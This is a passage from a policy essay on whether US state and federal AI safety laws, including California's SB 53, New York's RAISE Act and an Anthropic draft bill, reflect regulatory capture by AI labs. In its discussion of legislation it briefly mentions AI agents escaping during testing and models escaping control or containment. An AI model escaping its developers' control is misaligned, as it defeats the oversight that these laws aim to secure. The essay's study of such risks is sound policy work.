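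Meanwhile, in its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, for "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon later said that Encode had taken Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Like Sacks, he was raising the suspicion that a competitor might be using safety advocates, but the two men suspected different competitors.

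OpenAI and Meta spoke more favorably of SB 53 after Newsom signed it. OpenAI welcomed the law as a path toward harmonized federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step toward balanced regulation. Andreessen Horowitz remained critical. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law made some thoughtful allowances for startups, but said that regulating how AI is developed could squeeze them out and entrench the biggest companies.

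### The RAISE Act

The companies' positions on the RAISE Act are harder to establish. Jack Clark wrote on X in June 2025 that Anthropic had not taken a position on it. He thought some key definitions were too broad and unclear, and worried that multimillion-dollar fines for minor technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies. Bores replied that the bill did not cover small companies. They were talking about different firms. The bill exempted ordinary startups but covered well-funded labs with little revenue, which such a fine would hurt.

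Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called the bill stupid on X and said it would only hurt the United States. Late in the year, the AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, ran ads against it. The Verge estimated from Meta's advertising records that the ads cost between $17,000 and $25,000, a small sum for a group with members that large.

張 (2026), *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, alleges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the act for a year and then suddenly supported it a month after Hochul signed it. The dates don't fit this account. Bores introduced the bill in March 2025 and Hochul signed it nine months later, in December, so a year of lobbying would have to include either the months when he was circulating a draft or the talks over the chapter amendment. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed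 their support to *The New York Times* at the signing, not a month later.

The claim that the labs lobbied on the bill is much more plausible. It would be surprising if they had not, given how much the text changed. But lobbying can mean trying to soften or clarify a bill as well as trying to kill it, and Clark's public comments fit the first two aims better. The main evidence that Google and Meta lobbied is the report, which cites no lobbying records.

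The version of the RAISE Act that OpenAI and Anthropic supported was also different from the one they had lobbied on. By December, Hochul and the legislature had agreed to replace most of the bill's text with that of California's SB 53, which would bind both companies from 1 January 2026. Both companies said it was good to have similar laws in two large states, but they still wanted a federal one. Since they would have to comply with SB 53 anyway, a matching law in New York added little burden and made it less likely that the next state would write something quite different.

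The companies' support had limits. According to 張, when representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google appeared at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, they would not commit to withholding a model that had not passed independent safety tests, and they mostly avoided the question of legal liability. A ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was among the provisions that had been cut from the RAISE Act.

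Once a modest law is in place, opponents of further regulation can also use it to argue that no more is needed. Olney saw the same use for the Interstate Commerce Commission. Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testified for the US Chamber of Commerce that the council should consider whether its own AI bills were necessary now that the state had enacted the RAISE Act. The Chamber had written to Newsom two years earlier to oppose SB 1047.

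### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that lobby in California report their total lobbying spending each quarter and list the bills they tried to influence. They don't have to divide the total among the bills or say whether they supported or opposed them. A company that spent $200,000 in a quarter and listed SB 53 with 20 other bills might have spent almost all of it on SB 53 or almost none. New York's filings also list the bills but not the company's position on them.

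The super PAC Leading the Future is the clearest link between campaign money and one of these bills. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million, mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025 it chose Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, as its first target, citing the RAISE Act. The legislature had passed the bill, but Hochul had not yet signed it.

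A campaign like this can influence similar bills without changing any votes on the original, because legislators considering them can see what happened to its sponsor. It is also expensive, so its funders presumably thought laws like the RAISE Act would hurt them or the companies they invest in.

The super PAC's attack on the RAISE Act's sponsor should not be taken as OpenAI's own position on the act. Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI supported the signed law a month after the attack. Andreessen Horowitz does not purely represent small companies, since it has invested in xAI as well as in many startups.

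Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors AI safeguards. An affiliated super PAC supported Bores. In the election most closely tied to these bills, people at one leading lab therefore funded the effort to defeat the sponsor, while another leading lab funded groups helping him. Neither Anthropic's $20 million, which Sacks's allies can cite, nor Leading the Future's $100 million, which the sponsors' allies can cite, supports the idea that incumbents were acting together.

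### Why incumbents might oppose a law that favored them

Allies of SB 1047's sponsors inferred from large companies' opposition to the bill that it did not favor those companies. This inference could be wrong in several ways.

Incumbents compete with each other, so a law can help them as a group and still hurt most of them. Suppose a law shifts $80 million a year in profit from small rivals to five large companies, each of which pays $10 million a year to comply. The company whose customers care most about safety gets $60 million of that profit, and the other four get $5 million each. After compliance costs, the group gains $30 million a year, but the first company gains $50 million and the others lose $5 million each. Those four would oppose the law even though it favors incumbents as a group.

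This objection is sound in principle, and it fits SB 53 reasonably well, since one lab supported that bill and trade groups representing the others opposed it. It fits SB 1047 badly, because the incumbents with the least to change should have supported that bill. In 2024 those were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the three that had published safety frameworks, and two of them opposed it. Musk, whose lab was furthest behind on safety documents, supported it. Nothing in the bill or the labs' existing practices suggests that it would have hurt OpenAI more than xAI, though Musk may have expected it to.

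SB 1047's effect on open-weight models explains Meta's opposition better. Meta's Llama models were still under the compute threshold, but Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* said the next generation could easily exceed it, so Meta's concern was realistic. SB 53 did not make developers responsible for copies of their models modified by others, and Meta registered no opposition to it and later spoke well of it. But SB 53 also dropped the audits, the shutdown requirement and the bar on releasing unreasonably risky models, so it's impossible to tell which omission satisfied Meta.

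Google's and OpenAI's leading models were closed, so both companies would have gained customers, as opponents of SB 1047 said, if the bill had forced Meta to stop giving away its open-weight models. They opposed the bill anyway. Either they doubted this would happen, or they expected the gain to be smaller than the burden of the bill's other provisions.

A company may also oppose a state law because it wants a federal one, which was OpenAI's stated position on SB 1047. A company that hopes for a federal licensing system, as Altman did in 2023, could oppose a state bill as a poor substitute. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 therefore doesn't show that it would refuse rules that protected it.

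But OpenAI's preference for federal rules doesn't fully explain its opposition to SB 1047. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his, so he and OpenAI disagreed mostly about what to do in the meantime. The federal measures that Kwon praised were largely voluntary or still pending in Congress, and Trump revoked the executive order five months later. Anthropic also preferred a federal law and still supported SB 53. OpenAI later welcomed the lighter laws that California and New York enacted, so its objection to state regulation seems to have depended a good deal on the content of the law.

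Firms can also misjudge their own interest. Anthropic went from "too early" to cautiously favorable in about two months, partly because the bill changed and partly, it seems, because it was still working out its view. A company could also oppose a law that suits it for fear of what comes next. A lab willing to publish a framework might still worry that legislators would add audits and liability the following year. Amodei now presents such additions as one of SB 53's achievements.

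Executives' beliefs can also influence their companies' positions on these bills. Musk had warned about AI for a decade before he had an AI company to protect, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns, and Meta executives sincerely favor open models. In Yandle's parable, Baptists support a regulation on moral grounds and bootleggers support it for profit. A chief executive can have both motives, and people outside the company usually can't tell which one led to its letter on a bill.

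### What support or opposition can prove

These objections make opposition weaker evidence that a bill would hurt incumbents, but it is still some evidence. Suppose a large lab would oppose a bill one time in four if it expected to gain, for one of the reasons above, and three times in four if it expected to lose. One lab's opposition would then triple the odds that the bill would hurt incumbents. If OpenAI, Google and Meta decided independently, their opposition would multiply the odds by 27. Counting the support of Anthropic and Musk as evidence against this would reduce the factor to three.

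I think the opposition to SB 1047 is fairly good evidence that most incumbents expected to be worse off under the bill than without it. The three opponents shared trade groups and arguments, so their positions are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. But the evidence on the other side is also weak, because Anthropic's support was hesitant and Musk gave no commercial reason for his. The opposition was also sincere, since the opponents' trade groups still asked Newsom for a veto after the legislature had passed the bill and its text could no longer change. A company that secretly wanted the law would have been taking a foolish risk, because Newsom did veto it.

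Large companies' opposition to SB 1047 is weaker evidence about startups, because a bill can hurt both groups, and both opposed this one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) said that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If so, the large labs were objecting to having auditors and courts hold them to those claims, and a startup without such procedures would have had more to do. The $100 million threshold protected startups, but letters from OpenAI or Google can't show whether it was high enough.

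The companies' positions on SB 53 and the RAISE Act are weaker evidence than their positions on SB 1047, because they had less at stake. If compliance costs a company with $50 billion in revenue about $2 million a year, it has little reason to campaign for the law or openly against it. A company that mildly dislikes a law would probably leave the complaints to trade groups. A trade group's letter also doesn't show disagreements among its members, so we can't infer from CCIA's objections what Google or Meta would have accepted.

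Statements made after signing are the weakest evidence. OpenAI and Meta could not have undone SB 53 by criticizing it, and praising it gained them some goodwill in Sacramento. Their acceptance fits the view that incumbents had obtained a softer law as well as it fits the sponsors' view that the law was light from the start and the companies had exaggerated the danger.

A company's position can also change. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but a year later it asked California to extend the law, so its earlier lobbying is a poor guide to who would gain from the extension.

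## How the bills changed under industry pressure

Each of the three bills was milder in its last version than in its strictest one. This is consistent with the third position, that incumbents gained by weakening the bills, but also with legislators fixing mistakes or giving up some provisions to save the rest. Distinguishing these explanations requires identifying who wanted each change and who benefited from it.

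### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

Anthropic's letter of 23 July 2024 is the clearest record of a company asking for specific changes to SB 1047, and legislators amended the bill about three weeks later. Anthropic mainly wanted the state to punish developers whose poor safety work led to harm, rather than sue over the contents of a safety protocol before anything had gone wrong.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill after the August amendments |
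|---|---|
| No penalties before harm occurs, with narrow exceptions | The main penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety |
| No Frontier Model Division | Division dropped, but a new Board of Frontier Models took on some of its work |
| No customer checks by computing clusters | Checks kept |
| No uniform-pricing rule for compute and models | Rule dropped |

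Legislators also removed the perjury penalty and replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with "reasonable care". But they kept SB 1047's costliest requirements: the yearly audit, the ability to shut models down, and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which opposed the bill outright, got much less from the August amendments than Anthropic did.

Amodei described the bargaining in his December 2026 post, which 凤凰网科技 translated in full. He says he spent hours a day on the bill for several weeks, sketched alternative designs, discussed them with Wiener's team and wrote most of the letter himself. Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, and he thinks it nearly succeeded. They decided that even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic thought that conceding more would leave a bill not worth supporting. Anthropic published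 its cautious letter, and Amodei phoned Newsom to repeat the message. He also says an investor made "mafia-style" threats to push Anthropic into outright opposition. Amodei was defending his company's record, but his account fits the letters that Anthropic and OpenAI sent on the same day in August 2024.

On this account, Anthropic influenced the text more than any other company, but it was not yet big. It had about 500 employees, and Amodei says it did not count as a large company in 2024. Not all of its requests helped small rivals. The limit on early lawsuits helped every developer the bill covered. The pricing rule, which Wiener had offered as a protection for startups, would have bound labs that sold access to covered models. Removing it helped Anthropic, but the effect on startups is unclear.

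Newsom then vetoed the bill, giving its opponents everything they had asked for. The veto is the largest change in industry's favor in the history of these bills, and its cause is the hardest to establish. In a passage of the veto message quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "safety protocols must be adopted", but objected that the bill was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He also complained that it ignored small models, a point the trade groups had made. The public record doesn't show whether he was listening to them or had reached the same view himself.

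### SB 53 between July and September

The evidence for SB 53 is better because the same committee analyzed the bill twice, in July and September 2025, and listed what had changed in between.

| Provision | Draft of 8 July | After the 16 July hearing | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | None | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | Left blank | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
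| Theft of model weights that hurts nobody | Reported to the state | Reported to the state | No report required |
| Local rules on frontier models | Allowed | Allowed | Preempted |

Critics usually cite the audits and the fine, but these were the shortest-lived provisions of SB 53. Wiener's draft of 8 July had no audit requirement and no figure for the fine. The committee added audits and filled in the penalties at its hearing eight days later, and the September amendments removed the audits and cut the fine. The law is therefore a large retreat from the committee's version but not, on audits, from Wiener's 8 July draft.

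The changes to internal-use assessments and incident reports are more telling, because those provisions were in Wiener's own draft. It would have required labs to publish any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they used in-house, on a schedule they set themselves. Under the enacted law, the public sees none of these assessments. The July draft also required labs to report any loss of control of a model that caused "damage to rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. The enacted law requires them to report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the July wording, the 2026 attack on Hugging Face would arguably have been reportable, since the company had to spend money dealing with it.

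Some changes made the bill stricter. The July draft counted a risk as catastrophic if it threatened more than 100 people, and the enacted law lowered this threshold to 50. Several of the committee's other July additions remained in the law, including the duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours of an imminent danger to life.

The public record only partly shows who asked for the September changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", but it did not match each change to an opponent. Some matches are easy to guess. The trade groups' remaining complaints in September were about penalties, trade secrets and whistleblower rules, and the amendments had just cut the fine, made the internal assessments confidential and removed contractors from the whistleblower section. In August, OpenAI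 had asked California to accept federal or European commitments in place of the state's own rules. The September text includes a much narrower version of this idea, letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules that meet set conditions. If Amodei is right that the bill drew partly on an earlier, stronger Anthropic draft, Anthropic wanted more than the bill contained.

The ban on local rules attracted little notice because no city had a frontier AI law. In practice, it stops San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, from setting stricter rules on catastrophic risk than the state does.

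### The RAISE Act after the vote

New York legislators passed the strict version of the RAISE Act and then agreed to replace it. The chapter amendment removed the ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation (down from $10 million) and $3 million for later ones (down from $30 million), and replaced most of the original text with California's wording.

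Hochul's stated reason for the changes was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That fairly describes the bar on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, since a developer could not know in advance what a court would call unreasonable. It does not explain the cut in fines from $10 million to $1 million, since both figures are equally specific. More likely, the negotiators took California's figure along with its text. If so, the September 2025 concession in Sacramento softened both states' laws, and a company that had lobbied only in California would also have benefited from New York's lower fines.

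New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, registration with a fee, and an office that can add reporting duties, all of which California lacks. Its maximum fine is also three times California's, at $3 million, but only for repeat violations. None of these provisions looks like a concession to the companies.

Labs with little revenue also benefited from the amendment, because it left them only the lighter duties and removed the multimillion-dollar fines that Clark had worried about. Incumbents could easily afford the fine it removed, so they gained far more from the removal of a restriction on releasing models, which they might have had to fight over in court.

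### Testing the changes for capture

Carpenter and Moss's test for capture starts by defining the public interest, which is difficult for AI because people disagree about how dangerous the models are. For SB 53, one available benchmark is the policy advice that California commissioned from the expert group Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The Assembly committee presented the bill's audit requirement as a way to carry out the group's recommendation on third-party assessment. When legislators removed the audits to satisfy opponents, they moved away from a benchmark that the governor, rather than safety advocates, had ordered. The benchmark is imperfect because a compulsory yearly audit is only one way to get third-party assessment, and reasonable people could think 2030 too early or too late to require it.

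The test also requires that industry helped to cause the shift, which is harder to show. The September bill passed both houses by wide margins, so legislators probably had votes to spare, but they could not take Newsom's signature for granted. Amodei says that Wiener had to compromise until at least one large company besides Anthropic was neutral, and that the same condition had doomed SB 1047.

If he is right, "industry weakened the law" and "legislators traded strength for passage" describe the same event. Wiener gave up provisions because companies could otherwise have stopped the bill. The remaining dispute is over the baseline. Wiener's compromise should be compared with no law, since that is what he got the year before by holding out for more. Measuring what the companies gained requires a comparison with the law that would have passed without their involvement, which nobody can observe.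 Newsom might have wanted a light law anyway. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic chief Dario Amodei wrote that measures such as transparency laws were not enough but "have felt like all that was possible". Companies that had fought anything stronger helped create that feeling, as did many legislators' sincere doubts that the technology was dangerous yet.

The strongest argument for capture in SB 53 therefore supports only what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture. The SB 1047 veto would be corrosive capture if lobbying caused it, but there is no evidence for this comparable to the committee's admission that it was responding to the opposition. The RAISE Act falls between these two cases. Private talks after the legislature's vote moved its text closer to what the companies wanted, but California's law had already given Hochul an independent reason to want matching rules.

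Research on the AI industry's influence suggests that weak regulation is a likelier danger than rules that keep out competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They were much less concerned about the entry barriers that Andreessen and Sacks had in mind. Asked how industry exerts influence, 15 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, 10 the capture of academics and 9 the management of information. These counts reflect what experts think companies do and can't show whether the companies succeed.

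Still, the channels are recognizable in the three bills. The letters and campaign money were advocacy. Agenda-setting happened earlier and less visibly. By the time legislators wrote SB 53, the labs' voluntary frameworks had defined what a safety law would require. Information matters because only the labs know how much compute a model took or how often their agents escape during testing. Amodei argues that Anthropic's experience of training and releasing models gives it special insight into how a bill would work in practice, and he asks safety advocates not to dismiss its views as self-interest. He is probably right about the experience, but it also makes it hard for legislators to tell when a company is advising them and when it is protecting itself.

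Amodei says that in 2024 he read some public choice economics, the field that grew up alongside Stigler's work, to see whether the charge of capture held up. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics apply the idea to AI regulation in a way that makes basically no sense. That may be a good answer to Sacks, but it is a strange conclusion in a post in which he also says that neither California bill could become law until a large company agreed not to fight it.

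### Illinois restores the audit

Illinois followed California and New York with a law that goes beyond transparency, which is evidence against the view that weak laws crowd out strong ones. SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of large developers' safety practices, and it passed with broad support (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, saying he wanted states to build a national framework because many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). In September 2025, ten months before the Illinois law was signed, California had dropped an audit requirement that would not have begun until 2030.

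This supports Amodei's claim that modest laws lead to stronger ones. His view that Anthropic played a key part in Illinois is also plausible, though Anthropic's account of its own influence is not independent evidence. The summer's incidents can't explain the Illinois law, because the legislature had passed it by early June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Massachusetts may go further, with a Senate proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic is at odds with other big companies over the proposal. Amodei lists Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic has pushed for more than SB 53. The companies therefore no longer want the same outcome, if they ever did. Anthropic wants some duties that its larger competitors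 resist, and it already has outside evaluators working inside the company. A critic could reasonably call this raising rivals' costs, but those rivals are Google and OpenAI, which are also incumbents.

### Federal preemption

Every new state law increases the value of a federal law that overrides the states. Supporters of preemption argue that a tangle of state rules hurts innovation, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis of both sides. Opponents, including the Center for American Progress (2025), argue that blocking state laws could "entrench industry power" by undermining the regulators most willing to act. In June 2026, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

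The main federal bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June 2026 draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said Congress should narrow its preemption and strengthen federal powers before passing it. The two representatives introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

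In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, went through the 37 pages and found that they never mention Anthropic, that the section for findings is empty and that most of the fines are blank. A company spokesperson confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Its main terms are these:

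- Outside evaluators would assess the most powerful models every 180 days. The lab could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- The Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, at first for 45 days.
- The court could do so only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.
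- States could no longer apply their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. They would keep their laws on children, privacy and consumer protection.

Anthropic's draft takes its death toll and damage figure from SB 53, a disclosure law, where they help define which risks a company must write about and which incidents it must report. In the draft, they set what the government would have to prove to a judge before it could use an emergency power to stop a model.

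Hashim compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act and found that both would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the FRONTIER Act has standards and licensing for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm an order might do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving a dangerous model running. Hashim did think the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

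Within days, Anthropic agreed to revise one part of its draft, the preemption wording, which its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He added that some members of Congress have deep reservations about passing a law that doesn't limit AI regulation at either the state or the federal level. He defended the requirement to go to court by comparing it to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that the workplace safety law is tougher than Anthropic's draft because it lets a judge issue a temporary order without notifying the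 company.

Amodei said the draft only put part of Anthropic's published framework into legal language. He admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and said he had not read the text himself, because it was not a serious push for a bill. That makes the draft weaker evidence of a plan, but it does not explain why a quick, routine draft was so favorable to a company that might face a suspension order. Anthropic had a recent reason to care about such orders, because in June the federal government had cut off foreign users from two of its models by directive. Amodei also argues that rules that look lenient can work better, because an agency with unlimited power to block models need not be rigorous, while one that must justify itself in court has to be. This argument has some merit, but it supports judicial review, which a law could also provide after the government had halted the model.

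### Whether uniform, lighter rules are the larger prize

If preemption replaced state audits with a single national one, the savings on paperwork, considered alone, would help smaller regulated developers far more than the biggest labs. Suppose ten states each required a separate yearly audit costing $1 million. The $10 million total would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a lab with $50 billion in sales and 2 percent for a developer just over the $500 million threshold. Startups below the thresholds would save nothing, because the state laws don't require them to pay for audits.

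Suspending a developer's models costs it more the larger its sales. A 45-day suspension of all its models would cost a lab with $50 billion in annual sales about $6.2 billion. If the chance of that were one in a thousand each year, the expected loss would be about $6 million a year, three times the roughly $2 million that a large developer might spend on complying with SB 53. So a federal law that made suspensions rare and barred states from ordering them could easily be worth more to an incumbent than all the concessions it won in Sacramento and Albany. Other developers would also benefit in proportion to their sales.

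Anthropic's draft would also have covered smaller developers than the state laws do. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, a training run of 10^25 costs $10 million, which a venture-backed startup can afford. The draft kept a $500 million revenue test for the heavier tier of requirements, so the effect on a startup would depend on what the lighter tier required. Still, the low threshold is odd in a proposal from Anthropic, whose chief executive says the company designs its proposals to favor smaller competitors.

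No federal law has yet overridden the state laws, and Amodei says he now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a floor that states can exceed. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include required testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, and limits on how fast AI can be used to improve itself. A floor would let Illinois keep its audits and Massachusetts add evaluations every four months, so incumbents would lose most of what they could gain from uniform rules. Google and OpenAI, on the other side of the Massachusetts dispute, have more reason to want a ceiling that states cannot exceed.
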